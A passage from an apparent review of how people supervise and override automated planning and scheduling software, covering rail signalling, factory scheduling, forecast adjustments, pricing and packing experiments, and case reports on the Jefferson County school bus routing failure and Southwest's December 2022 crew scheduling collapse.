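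Some of the apparent differences between signallers may be differences between one day and the next. The researchers happened to observe three of the signallers twice. One behaved almost identically both times, and another behaved differently when there was disruption. The third intervened far more in one session than in the other, although he was at the same workstation and reported smooth running on both days. A manager who watched each signaller only once would be unable to tell whether a signaller was usually cautious or just cautious that day.

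The observer's presence may also have changed the signallers' behaviour. She asked them to ignore her, but some talked to her, and she counted this as time not spent on signalling. Others may have read the newspaper less than usual because she was there.

### Understanding the system and leaving it alone

After the session, each signaller rated 19 statements about ARS. They all agreed that it performs well in normal conditions, but they rated it poorly in disrupted ones, and most considered it less competent than themselves. They were more confident that they knew what ARS does than that they knew why it makes its decisions.

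Balfe and colleagues then compared the signallers who intervened least with those who intervened most, relative to others at the same workstation. Those who intervened least agreed more with the statements "I understand how ARS works" and "I understand why ARS makes the decisions it does." They also trusted ARS more and found it more reliable and predictable. Time spent monitoring had no clear connection with any of the signallers' answers.

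Understanding ARS could plausibly reduce intervention. A signaller who knows that ARS will favour the late express doesn't need to set its route by hand, while one who can't predict the choice may intervene to be safe. But leaving ARS alone could also lead signallers to feel that they understand it. The researchers didn't test anyone's knowledge of how ARS works. The signallers who intervened least also agreed more that ARS gives explicit information on its intended actions, even though it doesn't show which route it will set. Their answers may partly reflect a general liking for the system.

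The comparison is also small. After leaving out repeat sessions and two with significant disruption, the researchers had 19 signallers, with eight in the low-intervention group and five in the high one. In groups this small, a difference must exceed about one and a quarter standard deviations to be statistically significant, so the study would miss most moderate effects and exaggerate some of those it found. Comparing 19 answers for three activities means 57 tests, of which about three would look significant by chance. Nine tests were significant, which is more than chance would usually produce, but none would pass the standard correction for so many tests. The 19 signallers also included the one who chose not to use ARS at all. If he was among the five who intervened most, he would have had a large effect on their average.

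The paper's title overstates this evidence. Balfe and colleagues argue that understanding may matter more in real work than reliability or competence, which dominate laboratory research on trust. But the statistical result for one statement about reliability was nearly as strong as those for understanding. Competence had little chance to stand out because the signallers all agreed that ARS works well on normal days, so their answers varied little. The study does show that people can differ widely in how well they feel they understand a system they have used for years.

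The study by Balfe and colleagues doesn't show who supervised ARS best, because nobody recorded how many poor decisions ARS made or how much delay each signaller prevented. A signaller who seldom intervened may have judged ARS correctly or overlooked its mistakes. The researchers suggest that some signallers may have been complacent, since those who said ARS was easy to understand, and who trusted its decisions even when unsure about them, also spent more time on other things.

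### Does automatic route setting reduce the workload?

Balfe (2010), in *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems*, combined observation with video recordings, an experiment and interviews at signallers' workstations. She concludes that automatic route setting (ARS) reduces workload and improves performance, but signallers have few ways to direct it and get so little feedback that they find it hard to predict. Poor programming and planning data added to these problems, and ARS performed poorly during disruption.

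Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, in *Impact of Automation*, tested three levels of automation in a realistic simulator with expert participants. At the lowest level, participants set every route themselves. At the middle level, they could set up automatic routes, which send every train that reaches a certain point along the same path. If a train needed to go elsewhere, they had to cancel the automatic route and set another. At the highest level, they used ARS.

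Participants reported less workload at each higher level, in both normal and disrupted running. Their performance also varied least from person to person with ARS. These results partly conflict with the group's earlier interviews, which suggested that ARS had reduced signallers' physical work but perhaps increased their mental work, because they had to anticipate what it would do. The interviews also suggested that ARS brought no relief during disruption.

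Both findings could be correct. People in a simulator can compare ARS with manual work on similar trains, whereas signallers in an interview may compare a bad day with a quiet one. Real disruption also brings phone calls and hasty timetable changes, and ARS may route trains by the old plan until someone enters the new one. The experiment is better evidence that ARS can reduce workload, but the interviews are a better guide to what happens when ARS has the wrong data.

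The middle level brought much of the benefit, potentially at lower cost and with less complexity. It also avoids the difficulty of predicting what the automation will do, because a signaller always knows what a fixed route will do. The researchers did not measure situation awareness, so the experiment can't show whether ARS users understood the traffic less well than people who set every route themselves.

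### What factory schedulers do all day

Production schedulers, who decide what a factory makes and when, have to find out much more for themselves than signallers, who can see most of their trains on a screen. In the 1990s, Crawford, MacCarthy and Wilson developed ways to study schedulers through observation and interviews, including questions about decisions they had just made. MacCarthy describes a later study that used these methods in several industries. In most cases, a computer system had already generated the schedule, and the schedulers spent little of their time generating schedules themselves.

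Schedulers spent much more time making the schedule workable. The researchers call some of this work compensation tasks, which make up for faults in the organisation or its systems, such as an order that nobody placed on time. Schedulers also sorted and checked data from different sources, and passed on information that higher-level planners didn't have in enough detail. A scheduler might hear from the shop floor that a machine sounds wrong, which the software doesn't record, and move an urgent job before the machine breaks down.

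Much of this information came through personal contacts. Schedulers built networks of people who could warn them of trouble, bargain with them or do them a favour. MacCarthy also describes a study of a lingerie factory, where the manager who drew up the schedule spent a significant part of his time gathering information and solving problems. After the factory introduced a planning system, the manager and the line supervisors put the schedule together more openly, but the information gathering and problem solving remained. In a circuit board factory, McKay and colleagues found that the actual scheduling procedure differed from the official one, and that internal politics required more than one schedule.

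Schedulers differ from one another, as signallers do. Wiers studied four schedulers at a truck manufacturer in 1996 and recorded their decisions, the disturbances they faced and the results. The four made decisions in different ways, and some showed what MacCarthy calls nervous decision behaviour. So a firm can't learn how its staff use a scheduling system by watching one person, though observing one person's day can show why the official procedure doesn't work.

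### A scheduler who kept the software at arm's length

Boasson (2007), in *Human Aspects of Scheduling*, studied one scheduler, whom he calls Bob, at a plant near Washington, D.C., that makes liquid chemical products. He watched Bob draw up a weekly schedule and asked him to think aloud, then returned the next day to go over what he had seen. Bob's software could generate schedules, but he used it mainly as a display and built the schedule by hand. The case shows why someone might not let the software decide, but not how well people check its decisions.

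Bob looked for a workable schedule rather than the best possible one. He sorted the jobs by stock level only to find them on the screen. He then picked a job, checked whether it met all the constraints he knew about, and moved other jobs if it didn't fit. The software lacked many of those constraints, including shipping limits, operators' breaks and how many times a day a production line could switch products.

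Some of the missing facts were small. Bob's products were all mostly water, but slight chemical differences changed the weight of a pallet, and lorries have a weight limit. He allowed for this as he entered the demand figures, by grouping orders into loads that a lorry could carry. A company that counted only his changes to finished schedules would have missed this correction.

The company could have entered many of these constraints into the software, but nobody had. This seems to be partly because people disagreed about whose problem they were. Head office thought someone should settle the number of shifts and product changes before scheduling began, while Bob treated them as things he could discuss as he went along.

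Other knowledge is harder to put into a system. Boasson describes a researcher's attempt to compare new truck-routing software with existing dispatchers. The comparison failed because the dispatchers apparently did not enter everything they knew, and the researcher concluded that their information was too intricate for the system. Staff can enter a pallet's weight once because it stays the same for months, but a driver's mood or a lorry's progress through the gate may change before they can enter it.

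Bob left his office every five to ten minutes to deal with a problem. He had two mobile phones, a two-way radio and a fax machine, and carried a torch to check lorries' serial numbers in the dark. He had also taken on much of the work of a manager who had left two weeks earlier. Bob valued his trips out of the office, which anyone measuring his productivity would probably count as lost time, because talking to people kept him informed about the plant and on good terms with those whose help he might need. He even delivered the printed schedule by hand.

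Bob also left slack in the schedule on purpose. While Boasson was there, another plant ran out of packaging and asked for help. The slack let Bob respond to such requests by changing a day or two instead of redoing the whole week. It also let him choose whom to help, which was useful when he needed a favour. A program that minimised idle time would remove the slack and rate the new schedule as better.

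Boasson did not measure whether Bob's methods worked. The plant did markedly better than the company's others on every measure, but its success could have had many causes. Bob said that people considered all the company's schedulers about equally good, and admitted that nobody had clearly defined a good schedule. If the schedulers were equally good, Bob's scheduling can't explain the plant's lead, but without a clear definition the company had no reliable way to tell whether they were.

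### From drawing up plans to checking them

Bob's software was simple by the standards of 2026, when some planners work with generative AI, which can write forecasts, plans and explanations. *Augmentation or overwhelm?* (Shurrab and Jonsson, 2026) examines how this changes planners' work. It starts from a claim in earlier research that generative AI moves people's work from producing content to selecting and verifying it.

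They compared job advertisements from four companies that use or are building such tools, including Amazon and Colgate-Palmolive, with advertisements from eight that don't use them for planning. They also interviewed four senior managers but did not watch any planners at work. The advertisements from companies with AI put more emphasis on anticipating risks and coping with uncertainty, while the others stressed accuracy and following procedures. This difference may have other causes, since Amazon and Tesla probably looked for different qualities in planners than a traditional manufacturer did, even before they had generative AI.

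According to the Amazon manager, a planner can now ask an AI tool to explain an unusual change in demand and get an analysis in five minutes that used to take six to eight hours. The tool can also generate three hundred scenarios for a big event, whereas planners used to compare three. Reading each scenario for one minute would take five hours, which would use up most of the time saved.

Amazon therefore filters the scenarios automatically and sends people only those that deviate by more than a set amount. This makes the volume manageable, but people would not see a scenario that looks ordinary because it uses a false stock record. The manager also said that planners now make million-dollar stock decisions that once needed a senior manager's approval. If so, planners have more to verify and one fewer person to catch their mistakes.

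At Colgate-Palmolive, planners receive a forecast with a written explanation of a promotion's expected effect. Shurrab and Jonsson suggest that such explanations help planners make sense of the forecast, and propose testing whether the explanations reduce cognitive load more than numbers alone. The test would also need to measure accuracy, since a wrong forecast can come with a convincing explanation, as it did in the inventory tests.

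Companies may overwhelm planners by adding the work of checking AI to their existing duties, according to one paper. None of the companies studied was in this position, and the warning is based on theory and research on other jobs. Senior managers may also be the last to learn that planners are overwhelmed, because a planner expected to save seven hours with a new tool has little reason to tell a director that checking its output took six hours.

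### Errors that nobody noticed

An observer can see a planner phone a warehouse to check a figure, but not a wrong figure that the planner accepts without checking. Rare errors are even harder to observe. Balfe and colleagues watched signallers for 36 hours in total. If a workstation that runs day and night has one serious uncorrected mistake a month, 36 hours will contain an average of 0.05 such mistakes. The observer would most likely see none, even if the signallers never caught any. More than half of the sessions had no problems, so they provide little evidence of how signallers cope when ARS performs poorly.

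Researchers could estimate the number of missed errors by asking two people to check the same work separately. Suppose one planner finds 12 errors in a set of schedules and another finds 10, with 6 errors on both lists. The second planner found half of the errors that the first planner found. If the second planner also found half of all the errors, there were 20 in total. Together the two found 16, so they probably missed about 4.

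This works only if obvious errors are no more likely to be found than subtle ones. When both planners catch the easy errors and miss the hard ones, their lists overlap more and the estimate is too low. In the worst case, the remaining errors can't be seen on the screen, like the false milk record. If both planners find every visible error, their lists will be identical and the estimate of missed errors will be zero.

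## Operating records: when people override the system and with what result

Most planning software keeps a log of what it recommended, what the person decided and what happened afterwards. A retailer's log can grow by thousands of lines a week, so it covers far more decisions than a researcher could observe in person. But it seldom records why a planner changed an order, and it shows nothing about orders the planner examined and left alone.

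### What an override shows

Increases to a recommended order are easier to judge than cuts. Suppose the software recommends 60 cases of juice, the store manager orders 80, and the shop sells 72. The increase was good, because with 60 cases the shop would have lost 12 sales. If the manager had instead ordered 40 and sold all 40, nobody could tell from the log whether customers wanted 41 cases or 60.

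An override doesn't always mean that someone found an error. A manager may order extra juice because of a street party that the software could not know about, or because an empty shelf embarrassed them last month. Managers may also correct an error without an override. If a manager finds a serious mistake in the milk record and fixes it before the software places its next order, the log shows only an accepted recommendation.

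### One override rate, several explanations

Suppose a firm's software makes 1,000 decisions a month and 20 of them are wrong. Planners override 100 decisions, including 10 of the wrong ones. Precision, the share of overridden decisions that are wrong, is 10%. Detection, the share of wrong decisions that planners override, is 50%. A year later, planners override only 50 decisions a month. The drop has at least three possible explanations.

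| | Errors | Overrides | Overrides that hit an error | Precision | Detection | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 20 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 50% | 10 |
| Later: better software | 10 | 50 | 5 | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Later: less scrutiny | 20 | 50 | 5 | 10% | 25% | 15 |
| Later: planners choose better | 20 | 50 | 10 | 20% | 50% | 10 |

A director who sees only the override rate could take its fall as good news in every case. Reviewing the overrides would show whether planners had learned to choose better, but it wouldn't distinguish better software from less checking, because precision is 10% in both cases. That requires checking decisions the planners accepted. Of the 950 accepted decisions, 5 are wrong if the software improved and 15 are wrong if the planners checked less. An auditor who perfectly judged a random sample of 100 would find no errors about 57% of the time in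 the first case and 19% of the time in the second, so a single audit that finds no errors is only weak evidence that the software improved.

Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* describes research in which users made fewer adjustments as an algorithm improved. But the laboratory work on rare errors suggests that users would also catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, so a falling adjustment rate may reflect both better software and weaker detection.

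### Forecast adjustments in four companies

Forecasts are the easiest decisions to judge from a log because changing a forecast does not usually change what customers want. Researchers can therefore compare both the software's figure and the planner's with the same sales. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) made this comparison in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* for more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. In three of the companies, planners' changes improved accuracy on average. Larger changes tended to help more, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Increases were much less likely than decreases to improve the forecast, and were more often in the wrong direction.

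In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, an earlier article on the same companies, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) report that planners at the three that made food, medicines and cleaning products reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points. More than a third of their upward changes raised a forecast that was already too high. If they had made only downward changes, the error would have fallen by more than 20 points.

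Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, which planners may pick up from colleagues in sales and marketing. But the way companies record demand could exaggerate the difference. As with the loaves of bread, a planner's cut to a forecast can hold down sales and so look perfect. This matters less where a company records what customers ordered instead of what it delivered.

Large changes probably do better because planners tend to save them for events they have good information about, since senior managers will notice if one goes wrong. Planners seemed to make many small changes mainly to show that they were doing something. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early and accept the later ones unchanged as they tire. If so, a product's place on the agenda affects whether anyone overrides its forecast.

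The fourth company, a retailer, had four forecasters and over 26,000 forecasts a week, which would leave about 22 seconds for each forecast in a 40-hour week. The forecasters changed only about 8% of them. Their upward changes raised the average percentage error from 32% to 65%, but they often wanted a figure that demand would seldom exceed, rather than the most likely sales, so that shops would not run out. They might raise a forecast from 500 to 550 for that reason. Most of these changes were mistakes as predictions, though some may have been sound stock decisions. The company couldn't tell whether they were, because it had never worked out how much protection against empty shelves was worth paying for.

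Later research has not made the case for planners' judgement much stronger. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' changes improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of the products. The researchers found little evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked, and planners often seemed to react to irrelevant cues. A statistical correction for the planners' typical bias improved their forecasts, which suggests that a firm can keep the useful part of a planner's change and remove the rest.

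### How good the information has to be

A planner who knows something useful can still make a forecast worse by changing it too much. Say the software predicts 100 and a festival will raise demand to 110. A planner who adds 10 gets it right, one who adds 20 is as wrong as the software, and one who adds 30 is worse. A change helps only if it is in the right direction and less than twice the software's error.

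Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele derive the general version in the appendix to *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, a field experiment at a chain of spare parts shops. Leaving aside any average bias, what matters is how widely the forecast errors vary:

variance of the new error = variance of the software's error + variance of the changes + 2 × covariance of the two

The covariance is negative when merchants, the staff who manage the product range, tend to raise forecasts that are too low and cut those that are too high. To reduce the variance of the error, it must be large enough to outweigh the variation that the changes add. At this chain, the changes had a variance of about 2,361 and a covariance with the software's error of about −2,065, so they reduced the variance of the error by about 1,768. For every 10 units that a merchant added, the software's forecast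 had been too low by nearly 9 on average, well above the 5 needed to break even.

The same formula may explain why small changes did so badly in the four companies. If a planner nudges forecasts up or down for no good reason, the covariance is zero and every nudge adds to the error. Each nudge is small and does little damage, but making them takes time the planner could have spent finding out about the festival.

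### Two experiments with opposite results

Accuracy matters to a retailer mainly because it affects profit, and the evidence on profit conflicts. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, found that profitability fell by 5.77% when merchants at a car parts retailer could override the software. In the newer experiment by Kesavan and colleagues, which covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants, letting merchants change the forecasts raised profit by an average of 4.92% compared with full automation.

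Both retailers sold spare parts, so the trade alone can't explain the difference. One possible reason is that people stepped in at different stages of the process. In the newer experiment, merchants changed the demand forecast, and the software then used the revised forecast to work out the stock. A merchant who knows that a car model is becoming popular can pass that on without having to calculate how many brake pads each shop needs. Neither experiment tested this explanation, and the merchants or the software may have been better in one of them.

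In both experiments, merchants' changes helped with new products. Kesavan and Kushwaha found that merchants increased profitability for products whose sales were still growing and reduced it for mature and declining ones. In the newer experiment, merchants' changes cut the average squared forecast error by about 60% for growing products and made almost no difference to it for established ones. Growing products have short sales histories, so the software has little data to learn from. However, only 521 of the 17,476 products were growing.

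The profit gains were also very uneven. When Kesavan and colleagues ranked products by their gross margin in the previous year, the top tenth produced about two thirds of the net gain and the top fifth nearly all of it. Overrides reduced profit in three of the four lowest-earning tenths, though the evidence for one of these was weak. Yet among established products, merchants overrode about 82% of the higher earners, where overrides helped, and 79% of the lower earners, where they did little good or some harm.

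### Orders moved to quieter days

Managers sometimes override the software because it doesn't account for work they have to organise. Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, examined orders, shipments and sales for 19,417 product-store combinations in five supermarkets. Store managers consistently moved orders from peak days to quieter ones. They did this more for some kinds of product than others, depending on factors such as case size relative to average sales and the shelf space available.

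This makes sense for a manager whose staff have to unpack deliveries while the shop is full of customers. The software minimised a measure of cost that left out the work of handling goods in the store and the extra sales that fuller shelves might bring. The researchers then built a method that learned from the managers' changes. It spread the handling work more evenly than the managers did, while stock stayed in the store for about as long. The managers had identified a real gap in the software's objective, but their daily corrections were no longer the best way to fill it once the software accounted for it.

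*The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), the abstract of a talk on another field experiment, describes a similar pattern but links it to behavioural biases. Store managers constantly put off orders that the software recommended and rushed to place orders when it recommended none. An early order on a quiet day looks the same in the log whether the manager is saving staff time or is nervous about an empty shelf. Researchers need to measure the handling work to tell these apart, and a firm that treated all early orders as disobedience could end up paying overtime on busier days.

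### Packers who take a bigger box

Software in Alibaba's warehouses tells packers which box to use and how to arrange the items in it. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Van Mieghem and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for more than 5.8% of packages, usually by taking a larger box. Switching boxes takes extra time and packaging material. The researchers trained a program to predict when packers would switch boxes, so that the software could adjust its instructions in advance.

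A two-week test in 2018, with 757 workers and 782,360 packages, randomly assigned orders to the old or the new software. For packages the program had flagged as likely to cause a switch, packers departed from the instructions in 24.5% of cases with the new software and 30.1% with the old. Average packing time for these packages fell by 4.5%.

Part of the fall in departures was automatic, because a packer has no reason to switch if the software already recommends the larger box. That part doesn't show that packers became more obedient or that the old instructions were wrong. The time saved is better evidence that the new instructions suited the work. Whether it outweighed the cost of any extra cardboard depends on prices, but predictable departures at least show a firm where its software may be handling something badly.

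### Experience and local knowledge

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration in Gig Work* (Knight, Mitrofanov and Netessine, 2026) reports a test of software that helps Instacart's shoppers find products. These shoppers are gig workers who collect groceries in shops for online customers, and Instacart can't easily force them to use the aid. The appendix, which covers 139,045 observations, reports that the aid narrowed the gap between the upper and lower quartiles of refund rates by about 5% but had no clear effect on the gap in picking times. More experienced shoppers worked faster and had fewer refunds. Each unit of extra experience saved almost 80% more time on complex orders than on simple ones.

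This study is about help with a task, so it doesn't measure how well shoppers correct bad instructions. But it does suggest that an average over all workers and orders can mislead a firm deciding who should be able to override the system. An instruction that saves a newcomer from wandering around the shop may be useless to someone who has worked there for years.

In staff scheduling, too, managers know things the software cannot calculate. *Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions* (Kwon, Raman and Tamayo, 2022) studies managers who change automated schedules. Kwon's 2024 dissertation, *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores*, opens with a chapter, also written with Raman and Tamayo, on how managers can raise store productivity. Hosseini Dolatabad writes in *Why Supply Chains Still Need Humans in the AI Era* that store managers' changes often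 improve performance because managers know who works well together, who is unreliable and when the shop gets busy. The claim is plausible, but she gives no figures and cites no study to support it.

The effect of an override is also hard to measure from records. Suppose ten people normally sell $10,000 of goods on a Saturday, or $1,000 each. A manager expects a football crowd, adds two people to the schedule, and the shop sells $13,200, or $1,100 each. The change seems to have raised productivity by 10%. But suppose the original ten could have sold $12,000 to the same crowd, or $1,200 each. In that case, the extra staff added $1,200 of sales but reduced sales per person, and whether that was worthwhile depends on wages and profit margins.

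### Information and pressure

Across these studies, overrides do best when the person knows something the software doesn't, such as a coming promotion or the work of unpacking a delivery, and worst when they come from habit, a reaction to random swings, or somebody else's wishes. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research on a large retailer's data, reports that managers improved on the software when it had little past data or conditions were very uncertain, but did harm when they gave in to pressure from others.

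FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* gives figures from what appears to be the same research. Managers decided which products to stock in company-owned and independent shops. For company-owned shops, only 7% of their overrides were rejections of products the software had recommended. For independent shops, whose owners preferred to stock less, the figure was 37%, and managers often turned down products that would probably have sold. The software was the same for both, so the managers' overrides partly reflected who would complain.

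Such a rule about information is easy to apply in hindsight. A researcher may attribute a good result to what the manager knew and a bad one to bias, and the rule then predicts nothing because it fits any result. The comparisons between growing and mature products, and between owned and independent shops, are more convincing because anyone could sort the products and shops before seeing the results. The classroom inventory game also fits the rule, since people ordered more than the model's recommendation when shipments had gone missing.

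### The result of the rejected option

To judge an override, a firm needs to know what the software's decision would have led to, but the override usually prevents it from finding out. Judges who decide on bail have the same difficulty, because nobody learns how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed statistical methods for such gaps and estimated that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most overrode it no better than at random. Planners have different knowledge and incentives, so the percentage doesn't carry over to them.

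Planners tend to step in when something is unusual, so comparing overridden decisions with accepted ones doesn't show whether the overrides helped. Suppose accepted orders earn $80 on average and overridden ones $50. If the overridden orders were for products hit by a supplier's strike, they might have earned only $30 under the software's plan, and each override would then have gained $20 rather than lost $30. The comparison can also make overrides look better than they are. Planners who override mainly in the weeks before Christmas will have excellent figures whether or not their overrides help.

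### Blocking overrides at random

Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, found a direct way to observe the rejected option. They worked with Zalando, a European online fashion retailer whose software sets a discount for each product in each country. Category managers can replace the software's discount with a larger one that applies in all countries. Other managers approve these changes in batches that may contain thousands of products, and check only whether the overall level of discount is acceptable.

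The first experiment covered 32,000 products in 12 countries. The researchers used a model to predict which of the managers' price changes would do badly, then blocked a random subset of those changes. Managers had wanted to change the price of every product in this comparison, so the blocked and unblocked groups differed only in whether the change went through. Blocking the changes raised profits, most of all for the changes predicted to do worst.

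A second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries, including products whose prices nobody had tried to change. Blocking every price change reduced revenue and had no significant effect on profit. Changes that the model predicted would do well did raise profit, so blocking every change prevented good decisions as well as bad ones. Blocking only the changes predicted to do poorly again seemed to help, but this time the effect was not statistically significant.

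The larger experiment was not necessarily more sensitive, because managers changed about 7% of daily prices. If each change were worth €10 on average, the average gain across all prices would be 70 cents, which is much harder to distinguish from ordinary variation in sales. Comparing only the products whose prices managers wanted to change avoids this dilution. But managers must then submit their changes before they learn which ones will take effect, and they might take less care if they expect the firm to block half of them.

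Zalando's model rated each change by comparing its predicted profit margins for the human and the algorithmic price. On average, the ratings separated good changes from bad ones, even though this method could penalise managers who know about a fashion trend that has not yet reached the data. This is encouraging for fashion prices, but a similar filter in a replenishment system could block a manager who orders milk after a refrigerator fails, because the system would still count the spoiled milk as stock and the order would look wasteful.

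Average profit is also a weak test of whether overrides protect against rare disasters. Suppose one override in 100,000 prevents a loss of €1 million. This adds an average of €10 to the value of each override, but an experiment with 10,000 overrides would have about a 90% chance of including no such case and missing the benefit. Firms are also reluctant to randomise where a mistake could be expensive, so Zalando limited its first experiment to changes it thought would do badly.

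### When people change during the experiment

People may use overrides differently after a few months. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* describes a field experiment in which a pharmacy chain let store managers set prices. The managers began setting them only after two months, so an experiment as short as the one in Alibaba's warehouses would have shown almost no effect.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using the algorithm. The paper separates several effects that a single average would mix together.

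| The planner's situation | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| Has never had the software's advice | 60% |
| Gets the advice for the first time | 80% |
| Has had the advice for six months | 65% |
| Loses the advice after six months | 45% |

The advice immediately adds 20 percentage points, but habituation, the effect of getting used to the advice, removes 15, leaving an overall gain of 5. Wang and Baiocchi call the change in unaided performance the skilling effect. Here it is a loss of 15 points, because the planner now catches 45% of errors without advice, down from 60%.

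A common kind of trial randomly shows a person the advice for some decisions and hides it for others. If this planner took part for six months and formed the same habits as with constant advice, the trial would end by comparing 65% with advice to 45% without, a gain of 20 points. The true gain over a planner who had never used the software would be 5 points. This error arises even when the randomisation works as intended, because the advice has already changed how the planner decides without it.

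Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising people instead of decisions. Some would have the advice throughout, some would never have it, and others would start or stop at different dates. Comparing people who start in the tenth week with people who have had the advice since the first would show the effect of getting used to it. The design assumes that the algorithm stays the same during the trial, which would be hard at a firm that retrains its ordering software every month and a half. It also needs many participants, because each group must be large enough to compare with the others. Dividing the 24 merchants in the spare parts experiment among six groups would leave four in each, so one unusually good merchant could decide the result.

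## Case reports of schedules that failed under supervision

Firms avoid experiments that could strand thousands of people, so evidence about the worst failures comes mainly from inquiries. A good inquiry can work out who knew what on which day, which a log of overrides can't show. But it starts from a failure and looks back for causes, and the people it questions often have jobs or contracts to protect. Each of the first four cases below is a failure with an account from a regulator, an auditor or the operator. The fifth is a trial of a small shop run by a language model, in which people could watch the mistakes as they happened.

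### School buses in Jefferson County

Jefferson County Public Schools, which covers Louisville, Kentucky, was short of bus drivers and hired AlphaRoute, whose software worked out new school start times and new bus routes that needed fewer drivers. On 9 August 2023, the first day of the school year, buses ran late both morning and afternoon. WDRB (2023), a local television station, reported that the last students got off their buses at almost 10 p.m.

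The district then paid for an independent audit, Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program*, which gives most of the dates below.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2023 | AlphaRoute describes a plan that needs about 570 buses |
| 28 March | The school board approves start times that depend on the new routes |
| 8 May | AlphaRoute reports that it has finished a first round of routes |
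| 10 July | The district receives routes, but they are incomplete |
| About 17 July | The district receives the final routes, and staff find many faults |
| Early August | Managers have a list of schools where they expect late buses |
| 9 August | First day of school |
| 10–17 August | Schools stay closed |
| January 2024 | Auditors see buses arrive after the start of school at 10 of 12 schools |

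Three people followed the project for the district: its head of mapping, its chief operations officer and a retired chief of staff who had come back as a consultant. In January, they received a list of start times and charts of how many buses would be on the road through the day. AlphaRoute told them that students would have longer walks and rides, but not how much longer or how many students would be affected. Nobody could tell from this information whether a particular bus would reach its school on time.

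The nine coordinators at the bus depots, who normally draw up the routes, could have judged the plan better. They got access to the software in the spring, but managers told them to wait because the routes were unfinished. When they saw the routes in mid-July, they quickly found serious faults. The plan left out two schools almost entirely, and it had no stops for about 1,500 students who had kept their places at their old schools when the rules on school choice changed. Later in July, principals noticed that many runs were too long. Several days before term, the district's leaders had a list of more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late.

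Part of the lateness probably came from figures that nobody had measured. When AlphaRoute asked how long a bus needs at each stop, the district suggested 60 seconds plus 10 for each student, with a question mark after each number. AlphaRoute changed them to 30 and 5 in its notes. For a bus with ten stops and fifty students, loading would take about 18 minutes by the district's figures and 9 by AlphaRoute's. Most buses made three runs each morning, so a bus that needed the longer time would be more than 27 minutes behind by the end of the third.

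GPS records from 9 August fit this pattern, though unfamiliar routes and other faults must have contributed. Among buses with a recorded arrival, 45% were late to schools that started at 7:40, 74% to those that started at 8:40 and 82% to those that started at 9:40. The records may include some false alarms, because the district had not properly set up the system's boundaries around schools.

Repairing the routes seems to have caused new delays. AlphaRoute later pointed out that the district's system contained about 5,000 more stops than the company had delivered, and that on some routes nobody had updated the travel times or the bus's later runs. Prismatic Services found that staff had needed many of these stops to fix mistakes in the plan. Its estimates for six kinds of repair add up to about 5,000, enough to account for nearly all the extra stops, although neither AlphaRoute nor the district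 could say exactly why staff had added them. AlphaRoute and Prismatic may both be right, since adding a stop for a forgotten student corrected an obvious error but could make the bus late in a way that the timetable didn't show.

The coordinators also lacked information for the repairs. On most routes, the afternoon run no longer mirrored the morning one, so a student's two stops could belong to different depots, and nobody had given the coordinators a list of which depots shared which runs. They estimated the extra driving time with Google Maps or Waze. In January 2024, the district's buses made about 3,500 runs a day. At ten minutes a run, nine coordinators would have needed about 65 hours each just to look at them all.

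AlphaRoute and the lead auditor disagree about when the district could first have checked the routes. According to Louisville Public Media (2024), AlphaRoute says that it delivered a finished plan in May and that the district asked in June for an entirely new one with new data. The lead auditor says that the May files were incomplete and that the company shared them only so that staff could look at where the stops were, which would mean that staff had no full timetable to check before July.

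Louisville Public Media's *JCPS, AlphaRoute push back against transportation auditor* (2024) describes other objections from the company and the district, including one official's charge that the auditor had made false claims. But the same outlet's *Pollio, top JCPS staff send board a formal response to transportation audit* (2024) reports that the district agreed with nearly all the recommendations in the audit when it formally responded. A dispute over such a basic date is less surprising given that Prismatic Services' *Findings Regarding JCPS Transportation Efficiency and Effectiveness* (2024), a presentation to state legislators, describes little evidence of active project management or timelines.

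### Southwest loses track of its crews

Southwest Airlines used one program to rearrange aircraft and passengers after a disruption, and another, SkySolver, to find crews for the new plan. In December 2022, a winter storm led the airline to cancel 16,900 flights over 11 days, according to ch-aviation's *Southwest hit with $140mn fine after storm cancellations*.

The fullest accounts come from two witnesses at a US Senate hearing, *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*. Watterson (2023), the airline's chief operating officer, gave its version. Murray (2023) spoke for the pilots' union, which negotiates contracts with the airline and had criticised its scheduling for years. They blame different people but largely agree on the sequence of events.

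| Date in December 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20th | Managers tell the union that they have ample time to process the cancellations they expect |
| Evening of the 21st | Southwest begins cancelling almost all flights at Denver, until the morning of the 23rd |
| Dawn on the 22nd | Last-minute cancellations rise quickly, and schedulers have to redo the next day's plans |
| Midday on the 22nd | Southwest begins cancelling almost all flights at Chicago Midway, until the end of the 23rd |
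| 24th–25th | Crew schedulers tell dispatchers that they can't handle any more inquiries |
| 26th | Southwest decides to cancel two thirds of its flights for three days |
| Night of the 26th | Watterson tells staff that schedulers have to match crews to aircraft by hand |
| 30th | Southwest returns to a full schedule |

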